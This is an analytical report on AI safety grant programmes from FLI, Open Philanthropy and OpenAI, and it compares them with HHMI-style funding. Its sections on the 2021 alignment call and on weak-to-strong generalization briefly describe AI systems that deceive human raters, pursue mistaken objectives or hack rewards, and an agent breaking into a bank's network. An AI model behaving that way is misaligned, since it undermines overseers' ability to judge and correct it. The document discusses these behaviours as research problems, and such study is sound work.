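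The effect of Open Philanthropy's money is easier to estimate. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when the organization decided to contribute. After a year, six of them seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Without the extra money, the panel might still have funded some of the eight by cutting other grants.

### How much of the work was new?

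Open Philanthropy later tried to judge which projects would have happened without the call, though it had not studied them in depth and had little confidence in its answers. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened otherwise. Another eight awards went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway, and it had similar doubts about some of the six projects on policy and strategy.

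The institute also funded several people who had helped choose the topics. Russell co-wrote the research priorities, and five other winners commented on them, according to the acknowledgements: Dietterich, Roff, David Parkes, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman. These six received $1.18 million, a quarter of the money for project grants. Russell and Rossi were also on the institute's scientific advisory board. Dewey, who helped run the call, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which shared the largest award with CSER, as Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports.

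Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field and do not show that the panel judged unfairly, though they do create a selection effect. Russell later lectured widely about aligning AI with human values, but he had helped to put that subject in the call, so his later work is weak evidence of what the grant changed.

### Relabelling existing work

The institute expected some researchers to present their existing work as AI safety. In its answers to applicants' questions, it imagined a researcher who wanted to "repackage" a mainstream AI programme and replied that it would not fund "fishing for money". It promised not to renew any such grant made by mistake. Full proposals had to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's current research, and a committee would review each grant's progress every year.

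Despite these precautions, Open Philanthropy became somewhat more concerned that some researchers would describe their work as relevant to safety but carry on with what they would have done anyway. It did not accuse any particular winner or estimate how common the problem was, and nobody has measured whether it happened in this call.

New work is difficult to distinguish from a continuation of old work because good applicants build on their earlier research. Platzer had developed a tool called KeYmaera for proving that machines such as aircraft systems are safe, and he won $200,000 to extend it to systems that rely on AI. He stated this openly in his summary, and the project fits the call's interest in verification. The institute had asked reviewers to consider whether applicants were qualified for their topic, and well-qualified applicants usually already have a research programme close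 to it. Reviewers therefore had to decide how large a step counted as new work, and the call included no standard for deciding this.

Grantees' later papers also would not settle whether the funding changed their research, because text and citation measures are unreliable in a young field. A better check would be to ask grantees what they would have worked on without the money and see which projects they dropped.

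### Could $60,000 a year pay for a change of direction?

Many of the projects ran for three years with an average budget of about $60,000 a year, which surprised Open Philanthropy because it was less than the cost of one graduate student. The overhead cap left more money for research than an ordinary grant of the same size would have, though still not enough to pay for a student. If a university adds 15% to a project's direct costs, about $52,000 of the $60,000 is left for research, compared with $40,000 at a rate of 50%.

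Musk's conditions may have contributed to the low annual budgets. The institute could spend no more than $6 million of his money on the first round and had to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year. Short projects would therefore have left some of it unspent. If the institute had committed all of the first year's $2 million, including $300,000 for one-year projects, it would have had $300,000 left over in each of the next two years. To avoid this, Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Howie Lempel, helped to rearrange budgets, and many applicants agreed to spread their funding over a longer period. Spreading $120,000 over three years instead of two, for example, would cut a project's budget from $60,000 a year to $40,000.

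The institute also paid multi-year grants one year at a time, and warned that its committee might cut or end some of them. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan and hire. A professor who wants to move into a new subject usually needs a doctoral student or postdoc to do much of the work, and taking one on for three years with only one year's money is risky.

A small grant may even encourage relabelling. If it pays for only part of a student's funding, the professor must find the rest from another grant with its own subject. The easiest way to satisfy both funders is to choose a topic close to the laboratory's existing work. Open Philanthropy does not say whether this happened, but the size of the grants creates this risk even if every applicant is sincere.

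People with low costs and little to give up could do more with the money. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) explains that $49,310 from the institute and a small grant from Oxford would support a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and a website. This was a large sum for a tiny organisation, but AI Impacts was already working on the subject, so the grant paid for more of the same research.

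A professor could also spend $60,000 on summer pay or on time away from teaching. For someone whose work needs only mathematics, a few months could be enough to start on a new problem. The best example is Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI. He said in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) that the grant would start work on "unknown unknowns", situations that an AI system's designers had not anticipated. Seven months later he gave his presidential address on making AI robust. But Dietterich had signed the open letter before the call, so he was already moving in this direction, and the grant probably paid for a change he wanted to make.

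The average applicant had about a one-in-eight chance of a grant, and the average project grant was $149,000, so an initial proposal was worth about $18,000 on average. This was a good return on a few hundred words, but it would not compensate an established scientist for leaving a successful line of research. The call was better placed to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety but lacked the means than to persuade others to take it up.

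### Papers, workshops and a federal call

The call could also have changed the field by drawing attention to it. According to Open Philanthropy's second account, the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The workshop figure mostly shows how often grantees talked about their subjects. The institute's list of workshop participation and presentations includes blockchain workshops in Sydney and Hong Kong, and a television panel at Davos. A workshop that Steinhardt ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016 is better evidence because it reached people who could take up the research. Open Philanthropy considered it useful for building the field.

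Open Philanthropy thought the call had encouraged AI researchers in neighbouring areas to consider safety and made the subject seem more legitimate. It was unsure how large these effects were, and believed its own contribution to them was probably small because the call would have gone ahead without its money.

The most important influence may have been on the NSF. Russell persuaded the agency to include language similar to the institute's in a call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF programme director had contacted him partly because of the open letter, but did not know whether the grants had played any part. The influence may therefore have come from the letter, which cost very little, and from Russell's standing in the field. Open Philanthropy also thought that a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be related to interest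 in the call, but had no specific evidence of this.

Even a small change at the NSF could matter more than the grants themselves. The NSF's division for information and intelligent systems spent roughly $185 million in 2014. If the new language had moved only 2% of that towards safety, it would have added $3.7 million a year, compared with the $2.2 million a year that the institute was paying out. Nobody has estimated how much money it did move, and some of that money may have gone to work that researchers had simply described in the new terms.

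The call's effect on rejected applicants is unknown. More than 250 applicants spent time thinking about AI safety and did not get a grant. In Sweden, rejected applicants moved towards a call's topic about as much as winners did. If the same happened here, the call had a much larger signalling effect than the 37 awards suggest. But there is no public list of applicants, so nobody outside the institute can follow the later work of those who were rejected.

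### The narrower round of 2018

The institute had planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's donation on whichever areas of the first round proved most promising. When it announced a second call in December 2017, it focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could outperform people at every cognitive task, because few others were working on it. According to the institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), many new groups and funders had entered AI safety, but most of them concentrated on problems with current systems. Proposals therefore had to deal with AGI directly or explain why their work was a necessary step towards making it safe. The institute did not claim that the first round had shown AGI research to be the most productive area.

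The institute also collected suggestions from AI safety researchers and published a list of projects it wanted to see, although applicants could propose others. It expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related technical fields and 30% on everything else. Project grants would now range from about $50,000 to $400,000, closer to what the panel had actually paid in 2015.

In 2018, the institute announced ten grants worth $2 million (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). The average grant was $200,000, about a third more than the average project grant in the first round. Two grants, for a governance programme under Allan Dafoe at Yale and a study of safety agreements in an AI race, made up about a quarter of the total. Marcus Hutter, at the Australian National University, won $276,000 to study how people could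 control a theoretical model of universal AI. Two of the winners, Owain Evans at Oxford and Stefano Ermon at Stanford, had also won in 2015.

The narrower scope made relabelling harder, since a proposal to make current software more reliable now had to explain its connection to AGI, though a skilled applicant could still write that explanation without changing the research. The institute kept its rule against "fishing for money", the 15% limit on overhead and the yearly renewals. It added cloud computing to the expenses a grant could cover but still refused to pay for computing facilities, so its grants remained a poor fit for safety research that depended on training large neural networks.

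## Calls that named their topics: Open Philanthropy in 2021 and 2023, OpenAI in 2023

The Future of Life Institute accepted almost any proposal that might make AI safer, and deep learning made up a small part of what it funded. Open Philanthropy set narrower limits in its October 2021 call for alignment research. It was worried mainly about advanced AI built from large neural networks, so it asked only for projects that worked with deep learning systems. It also named four research directions and told applicants to propose work within one of them.

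### Four directions from one account of the problem

Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy started from the ways training might go wrong. A draft of the call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, describes two dangers of training a neural network by rewarding it for behaviour that people rate highly. First, people may be unable to rate the behaviour correctly because it is too complicated or takes too long to check, and a capable system might learn to deceive them. Second, even with good ratings, the system might learn the wrong objective and pursue it skilfully in situations that never came up in training. For example, if the fragile boxes in a training warehouse always sit on the top shelf, a robot may learn to be gentle with whatever is on a top shelf. In a warehouse that keeps its glassware on the floor, it would work just as fast but break the glass.

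Two of the four directions dealt mainly with the ratings. Under "techniques for enhancing human feedback", Open Philanthropy wanted ways to produce good reward signals for tasks that people find hard to judge. Someone who cannot check a 90-page contract might still rate it accurately if a second model pointed out the suspicious clauses. Under "truthful and honest AI", Open Philanthropy distinguished truthful systems, which avoid saying false things, from honest ones, which accurately report what they believe but can be mistaken. Either kind could help people give better ratings by telling them what its actions would lead to.

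Interpretability research addressed the danger of wrong objectives. If researchers could match parts of a network to algorithms a person can follow, they might find a bad objective before it caused harm. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted to extend such work to larger models. The remaining direction, "measuring and forecasting risks", covered both dangers. It included work on reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and on how such risks change as systems improve.

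A few people chose and described these topics. According to *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (Bergal, 2021), Bergal and Beckstead worked on all four directions. Their colleague Ajeya Cotra helped with human feedback, and two outside researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, helped with measuring risks and truthful AI. Steinhardt and Evans had both won grants in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call, which therefore had some influence on this one through its grantees.

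### What readers of the draft could change

In late summer 2021, Open Philanthropy posted a draft of its call on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. It invited suggested changes to any part, including the structure, but said it was unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. It hoped for comments within about a week.

One reader suggested that a lot of useful and underfunded safety research wasn't specific to deep learning, and asked whether a later call might cover it. Open Philanthropy replied that the call was an experiment and that it was open to suggestions. It said it would consider projects that also applied to other kinds of AI, but would judge them on how well they addressed the problems of deep learning. A researcher with a general theory of AI behaviour could therefore apply, but had to argue that it would help with those problems.

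In the unfinished draft, the section on truthful AI included a reminder to add more reasons why the work was good, and the final version adds the argument about better ratings. The writers had evidently settled on the topic before they wrote out the case for it. This is common when a few people draft a call quickly, and they may have had the reasons in mind all along. But it meant that the forum's readers had little chance to change the funder's agenda, though they could improve its explanation.

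Open Philanthropy raised the maximum grant from $750,000 to $1 million and moved the deadline from 1 December to 10 January 2022. It did not say whether readers' comments had prompted the changes.

### Who won the 2021 grants

Anyone, inside or outside a university, could apply for up to $1 million over at most two years. Open Philanthropy planned to screen proposals by late February, question or interview some of the remaining applicants, and decide by late March. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months. The grants were not renewable, though Open Philanthropy might invite the best grantees to apply for larger ones.

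These terms removed two of the obstacles that deep learning researchers had faced in 2015, because the grants were much larger and covered computing. Open Philanthropy used its draft application form to encourage budgets with more computing than academic grants usually include, and in the final call it offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models.

The awards eventually totaled $16,604,737, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy put the total at $14,459,002 in an earlier version of the announcement, so the funder added about $2.1 million after the first awards in April 2022. Good Ventures names 24 recipients, but its list may be incomplete.

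| Direction | Recipients named | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | Dan Klein (Berkeley), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 | Samuel Bowman (New York University), Yoav Artzi (Cornell) |
| Interpretability | 6 | David Bau (Northeastern), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
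| Other | 1 | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

If the list is complete, the average award was about $692,000, more than four times the average project grant in 2015. That is nearly $350,000 a year for two years, which would pay for several doctoral students. But a doctorate takes longer than two years, so a professor who started students on a new subject needed other money for them to finish. In Britain, researchers tended to drift back to their old subjects when a directed grant ended, and a short grant with no right of renewal does little to prevent that.

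The call listed measuring risks first, but the topic came last in the awards. Perhaps few people applied to work on it, their applications were weak, or Open Philanthropy preferred other proposals. Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of proposals in each direction or divide the money by direction. Listing a topic did not guarantee much research on it.

None of the four directions began with this call. The Future of Life Institute had funded research on human preferences and explainable AI in 2015, and by 2021 companies were training language models on people's ratings. Truthful AI was the least familiar as a safety topic, yet it had the most recipients. Several of them, including Klein and Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, were established researchers in language processing, where accurate answers are an ordinary goal. They may have had to change direction very little, which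 would fit Myers's finding that scientists mostly apply to calls close to their own work.

The call could still have mattered by leading such people to think of their work as alignment research, or by funding students who stayed in the field. Outsiders cannot check this because, as in 2015, the names of the rejected applicants are not public.

### A call for one kind of test

On 10 November 2023, Open Philanthropy announced a funding call only for benchmarks for AI agents. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. Open Philanthropy defined an agent as a language model combined with a program that carries out the actions the model selects, such as opening a web page or running code, and returns the results to the model.

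Experts disagreed about how soon such agents might do most human jobs or cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks could not resolve this disagreement. Most of them measured how well a chatbot answered self-contained questions, and many of the tests for agents used games or simple web searches. An agent could pass them all and still be useless at work or dangerous in untested ways.

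Cotra, who had drafted most of the call, asked for three qualities:

- Performance on the test should reflect what agents can do in the real world. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from actual professions, and set a higher standard for games because optimists and sceptics would interpret the same score differently.
- The hardest tasks should matter. They should take a human expert at least a few hours, in a job that is fairly common and well paid.
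- Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, so that a benchmark gives some warning. Partial credit for unfinished tasks could help.

In return, Open Philanthropy would accept benchmarks with as few as ten or twenty tasks, tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run, and scores that depended on human judgement. These features make other laboratories less likely to adopt a benchmark. WebArena, one of the existing benchmarks the call cited, had 812 short tasks. The call may therefore have influenced what kind of agent benchmark researchers built more than whether they built one.

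Grants were to be about $300,000 to $3 million for six months to two years, including computing costs. Open Philanthropy wanted tests of how well agents could perform, and excluded tests of whether a model had good values or refused harmful requests. An AI safety researcher could not use this call to measure deception unless the measurement also tested ability.

Open Philanthropy reported that one of the awards gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based work by software engineers, managers and accountants. Another gave Princeton $1,045,620 for a benchmark of software engineering. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* records a third, of $1,052,500, for tests of whether agents can speed up AI research. At the average size of these three awards, the $25 million that Open Philanthropy had awarded when it closed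 the call in July 2024 would pay for about 28 projects.

Better tests can also help companies build more capable agents, because developers improve what they can measure. One critic objected that at least two grants had gone to professors who were developing agents, including the leader of the Princeton project. Such people know where agents fail, which makes them good test designers, but they also have a reason to want agents to improve. Before it issued the call, Open Philanthropy had considered the risk of speeding up AI and decided that the benefits were greater. Its rules excluded projects whose main aim was a better agent, but they could not stop developers from using the finished tests to build one.

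### Was agent testing growing already?

Several groups were building tests for agents before November 2023. Open Philanthropy's examples of eligible work included WebArena, Mind2Web, GAIA and MLAgentBench, all from 2023, as well as tests that Anthropic had listed in its safety policy. It also pointed to tasks by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the call that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began.

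At about the same time, METR was asking outsiders for much the same thing, offering a bounty for agent tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20. The UK's AI Safety Institute was using METR's format for tasks. Open Philanthropy therefore joined a movement towards harder agent tests that was already under way, and probably made it bigger and faster.

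Open Philanthropy issued a second call on the same day as the benchmark call, inviting many kinds of research on the effects that language models might have in the next few years. Both calls were open to anyone, and Open Philanthropy handled applications as they came in. Coefficient Giving reports that the second call closed in May 2024 after only $2 million in grants, less than a tenth of what the benchmark call paid out.

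Cost may explain some of this gap, since benchmarks need engineers and computing while a survey of experts does not. But applicants for the benchmark money also had a detailed specification and several published examples to build on. Azoulay and Li advise funders to name topics when they can specify the output, which fits this pair of calls well. The open question about future effects may have been just as important, but it had no standard product that a team could propose.

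### The 68% figure

Near the end of 2024, an outside analyst spent a few hours sorting the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database. The analyst counted $28 million in grants for technical AI safety research that year, of which about $19 million (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of these grants came from the 2023 call. Funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022, and the analyst thought very little of the money went directly to making AI systems aligned or controllable.

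The analyst classified all but a few grants by title alone and warned that there were errors. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that two months of the year remained and that the database did not yet include every grant the organisation had approved. The $28 million was therefore a modest underestimate, and comparisons with 2022 and 2023 were unfair. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of AI safety training and recruitment from a separate budget.

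Missing grants could lower the percentage, but it would take about $10 million in unlisted grants, none for evaluations, to bring evaluations below half of Open Philanthropy's total. The grantmaker also agreed that many of the year's grants came from the benchmark call. It is reasonable to conclude that this one call accounted for most of its technical grants in 2024, even if the true share was nearer 55% than 68%.

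The claim of an 80% fall is weaker. If $9 million was left for other subjects in 2024, the 2022 total must have been about $45 million. Awards from the 2021 call, which the database dates to April 2022, would make up roughly a third of that. Open Philanthropy counted those grants in a single year, but researchers spent them over up to two years. A professor who received a $700,000 interpretability grant in April 2022 could still have been paying students with it in early 2024, when the database showed little new money for the subject. Work on the older topics therefore probably declined less, and later, than the awards did.

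Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending, and that staff who looked for good projects they were missing found surprisingly few that were ready to start. The funder's available assets had also fallen by half in the early 2020s before regaining part of the loss. The staff shortage may have made a narrow call more attractive, since a small team can judge thirty benchmark proposals against the same criteria more easily than thirty unrelated ones. If so, the design of the call and the lack of staff both pushed the portfolio towards evaluations, and the grant totals are not enough to separate their effects.

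### Were the tests worth it?

The analyst feared that evaluations would produce detailed accounts of how dangerous AI systems came about without stopping anyone from building them. The grantmaker accepted that tests do not create new ways of making AI safe, but argued that the results can show people what a model can do and how fast it is improving, and so persuade them to invest in safeguards that take money and effort.

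The two sides disagree about what companies and governments do with bad test results. Suppose a test shows that an agent can break into a bank's network. If the company has promised to hold back such a model until it has stronger protections, the result could delay the release. Without such a promise, the company may publish the score and release the model anyway. Because a funder can pay only for the test, the test's value depends on laws and company policies that the call did not directly influence.

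Open Philanthropy continued in this direction with a new call for evaluations in February 2025. Coefficient Giving explains that the 2023 call had not focused solely on abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. The new call gave these abilities more weight and added the science of evaluation and access for outside testers. In the same period, Open Philanthropy also launched a much broader technical call covering 21 research areas, so the concentration of 2024 did not become permanent policy.

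### One funder's grants and the whole field

The 68% figure describes one organisation's grants, and the field's effort could have changed much less. In a hypothetical field that spends $100 million a year, one funder provides $28 million and raises its spending on evaluations from $2 million to $19 million. Everyone else spends $72 million, with $10 million going to evaluations throughout. Evaluations rise from 7% to 68% of the funder's spending, but only from 12% to 29% of the field's.

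The change in the field could be smaller still if other funders left evaluations to Open Philanthropy and funded other work. It could also be larger if professors who won benchmark grants recruited students to the subject, or if rejected applicants built their tests anyway. Grant databases also don't cover the safety research that companies fund themselves.

To measure how the field changed, someone would have to count the papers on each topic and the people working on it, including those Open Philanthropy never funded, and check whether work on evaluations grew faster after November 2023 than before. This comparison would not isolate the call's effect, because agents improved quickly over the same months and researchers would have wanted to test them whoever was paying.

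### OpenAI's grants and OpenAI's question

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. That December, the company announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a call offering $10 million for outside research on the problem, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt's philanthropy reportedly provided at least half of the money.

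OpenAI offered laboratories, non-profits and individuals grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It offered graduate students a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants were asked to be brief and concrete, and to explain why their work mattered for alignment. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, while Open Philanthropy had given itself about eleven weeks in 2022. Winners had to send a short email every quarter and make their results public. OpenAI also hoped to pay students' computing money to them directly, so that universities would not decide how they used it.

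OpenAI required no experience in alignment and said it especially wanted newcomers. It listed weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge the output of other AI) as topics of particular interest, then gave a looser list that included honesty and evaluations.

The first of these was the team's own new line of research. The paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which came out in the same week as the call, asks whether a less capable supervisor can train a more capable model. Superhuman models did not exist, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on a task with correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They summarised the result as the share of the gap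 that the large model had recovered:

performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model with correct answers − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% when trained on weak labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the result is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%. A result of 0% would mean the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% would mean the supervisor's mistakes did no harm.

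Collin Burns (2023) presented the findings a few days earlier in a talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Across 22 language tasks, the large models usually did better than their supervisors but clearly worse than when trained on correct answers. Encouraging the large model to trust its own confident predictions helped on about three-quarters of the tasks, in one case raising accuracy to over 80% with a supervisor that scored about 60%. Results were poorer on predicting which answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies train chatbots. Burns warned that future models may be very good at imitating human errors, which would make the real problem harder than his experiment.

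Burns spent much of the talk inviting his audience to work on the problem. He told them that the work needed little computing power and no background in alignment, that the question was interesting even to someone who did not care about alignment, and that his team would release its code. This makes it easier to switch topics in a way that a bigger grant does not. A researcher who studies learning from noisy labels could start within days, using skills she already had.

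He also described more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper, alongside $7 million in grants. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants, which also covered other topics. Keeping the prizes would have tied about a fifth of the programme's money to OpenAI's own paper.

### Following the paper or the money?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the only topic in these three calls that barely existed in AI safety beforehand. Burns presented it as a new research direction, and his team named the effect. The underlying idea is older, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) connects it to established fields in which models learn from unreliable labels or their own predictions.

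Outside researchers took up weak-to-strong generalization before OpenAI could have paid them. In February 2024, the month applications closed, Sang, Wang and colleagues published a follow-up, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. They improved the supervision by combining several weak models and by giving human judges AI assistance, and tested the combination on science questions. By the end of the year, at least three other groups had proposed theories of why the effect occurs. Also by then, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* had traced it to examples containing both an easy pattern, which the weak model can label, and a harder one, which only the strong model can learn.

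This is a clearer case of a topic spreading without grants than the Swedish one, where applicants may already have been moving towards the subject. But it does not show that the call caused the spread, because the paper, the code and the money appeared together. A striking result about GPT-4 from the company that made it would have attracted follow-up work without any grants. Some early authors may also have hoped to win a grant.

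The few grants that are easy to trace range from very close to OpenAI's agenda to quite far from it. Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist, received $133,000 from OpenAI to study when weak human supervision can improve strong models, which is almost exactly OpenAI's own question, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*. One contributor to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges a Superalignment grant, though governance was not among the topics OpenAI named. The grant may not have paid for that work, since researchers with several sources of money may thank all of them.

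A company that sets topics for outsiders has an advantage because its researchers see problems in the newest models early, but it also has a stake in the answers. All of OpenAI's topics were about how to control superhuman AI, on the assumption that someone would build it, perhaps within ten years. OpenAI did not ask whether companies should build it at all. Interpretability and oversight were already common subjects in alignment research, so for these OpenAI mostly added money to work that Open Philanthropy and others had been supporting.

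### After the superalignment team

The team lasted a few months longer than the application period. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved their team. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune listed Burns and Jeffrey Wu, who had also worked on the paper, among others who had left by August.

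Grants that OpenAI had already awarded did not end with the team, and the governance paper acknowledged the programme in July. But OpenAI had also promised winners a shared online workspace with its researchers, and had planned office hours where they could discuss their work. Several of the people best placed to advise them had now left. For a newcomer to alignment, losing a mentor could matter more than losing some of the grant.

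The fellowship was initially for one year, and OpenAI had hoped to extend it if it went well. OpenAI later supported outside research in other ways. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million from the company for The Alignment Project, a global fund run by others. In 2026 OpenAI started a new safety fellowship. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* contrasts it with the company's record of closing safety teams, including the superalignment team, to which it had once pledged 20% of its computing power.

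## Funding people and paying prizes

The student fellowships in OpenAI's fast grants funded individual students, though only for a year. Most of the other money in the AI safety calls described so far went to projects that applicants had planned in advance. A funder can avoid requiring a plan by choosing a researcher and letting them decide what to study, or by naming a result and paying whoever produces it.

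### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it very unlikely to work. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. The method worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. He later wrote that NIH would have ended his funding if he had not obtained strong results in time. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and test whether scientists take more such risks when their funder tolerates failure.

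The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that says it funds "people, not projects", is an example of a funder that tolerates early failure. Universities nominate candidates, and HHMI appoints the winners for about five years and usually renews them at least once. At the first review it asks for only five papers and a short plan, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's publications affected the second decision but had no detectable effect on the first, so HHMI did tolerate early failure in practice.

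Azoulay and his co-authors followed 73 biologists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards, who relied mainly on NIH grants. The HHMI scientists had stronger records from the start. To allow for this, the study estimated each scientist's probability *p* of an HHMI appointment from their record, laboratory type, gender and career stage, and gave each award winner a weight proportional to:

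p / (1 − p)

The study weighted award winners by their chance of appointment, so that one with a 50% chance counted as one person and one with a 10% chance counted as a ninth of a person. It dropped 49 scientists who had no close match in the other group.

| Outcome after appointment | HHMI scientists compared with weighted award winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
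| Papers among the most cited 1% | About 96% more |
| Papers that did worse than any of the scientist's earlier ones | 35% more |
| Overlap between the subjects of earlier and later papers | About 10% lower |

The extra failures are the best evidence that HHMI changed how these scientists worked. If the institute had only picked people who were about to do well, they would have produced more successes but not more failures. The gains also came late. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments and began to diverge only after four or five, by which time many ordinary grants would have ended.

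### Talent, money or freedom?

HHMI chose its investigators because it expected them to do outstanding work, and their output was already rising just before their appointments. HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting people who were ready to branch out. Azoulay and colleagues reply that similar judges chose the award winners, but accept that they cannot rule out this explanation.

The study also cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. HHMI budgets were generous, and its investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. HHMI investigators received better feedback and may have attracted better students. Each trained an average of 1.13 people who later won early-career awards, compared with 0.23 for the NIH-funded scientists. When HHMI investigators applied to NIH, its panels gave them worse scores. This fits the penalty on risky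 work at NIH, though scientists with other money may also have put less effort into their applications.

Interviews in the Netherlands give a better idea of what researchers do with freedom. In *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, Franssen, Scholten and colleagues (2018) studied three winners of the Spinoza prize, which rewards past work with money for future research. They compared the prizes with five large project grants in the same research groups. Those grants had no set topics either, so the main difference was that applicants had to write a proposal.

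The grant winners had usually done the riskiest part before they applied. One geoscientist's project developed a way to estimate ancient temperatures, based on a pattern a postdoc had found by accident. A mathematician whose first proposal failed spent years making sure her strategy would work before she won. The proposals included risky elements, but the projects did not depend on them. Doctoral students also did much of the work, and they needed enough results for a dissertation.

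The Spinoza winners spent their money on things that are hard to put in a proposal. A professor of geosciences wanted to hire a geneticist, but her managers refused, so she paid the first five years of the salary from her prize on condition that the institute would then take over. She would have been very unlikely to win a grant for this, because she had no record in genetics and could not have supervised students in it. A humanities professor built a network of about 500 scholars to write an encyclopedia of European culture. A mathematician spent about half of her prize on a colleague who was good at running a department.

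Franssen and colleagues show that a proposal can restrict even researchers who are free to choose their topic, though they studied only three cases, all of people at the top of their fields. They do not recommend replacing grants with prizes, since Spinoza winners have often won large grants already.

### Would a longer grant be enough?

Most funders cannot copy HHMI, but they could easily make grants longer or larger. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors what they would do with such a grant. Each professor imagined a grant for any research, with its size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years) set at random. They then chose the two most important changes they would make from a list of five that included taking on riskier projects and working faster.

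Doubling a grant's length made professors about four percentage points less likely to choose working faster. It had no clear effect on risk overall, but it raised tenured professors' interest in riskier projects by about seven points more than untenured professors'. Larger grants mainly led professors to expand projects they already had. Changes of 15–30%, which funders might realistically make, altered each of these choices by only one or two points. Professors also valued money far more than time, and on average would give up only about $57,000 of a $782,000 grant for an extra year.

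These effects are much smaller than HHMI's, but the survey changed only the length and size of one grant. HHMI also changed how scientists kept their funding, which probably mattered more for many of them. A professor who must soon win another grant may avoid risk even if the current one is long. The survey also measured only what people said they would do, and about 3% of those invited completed it.

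The finding about tenure conflicts with evidence from the European Research Council. The review *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study in which the council's grants made early-career winners more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but had no such effect on advanced researchers. A large European grant may give a young scientist some of the security that tenure gives an American professor. The review also reports that in Japan, competitive grants were associated with more novel work than internal university funding was, but only among high-status researchers. Among low-status researchers, they were associated with less novel work. How researchers use freedom therefore seems to depend on what happens to them if their work fails.

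### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy applied this approach to doctoral students in machine learning. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) announces about $1 million over five years for that year's class, which Open Philanthropy chose from 397 applicants. The announcement gives the number of fellows as four but names five. The classes of 2019, 2020 and 2022 had eight, ten and eleven fellows, and the four classes from 2019 to 2022 cost about $7.5 million in total.

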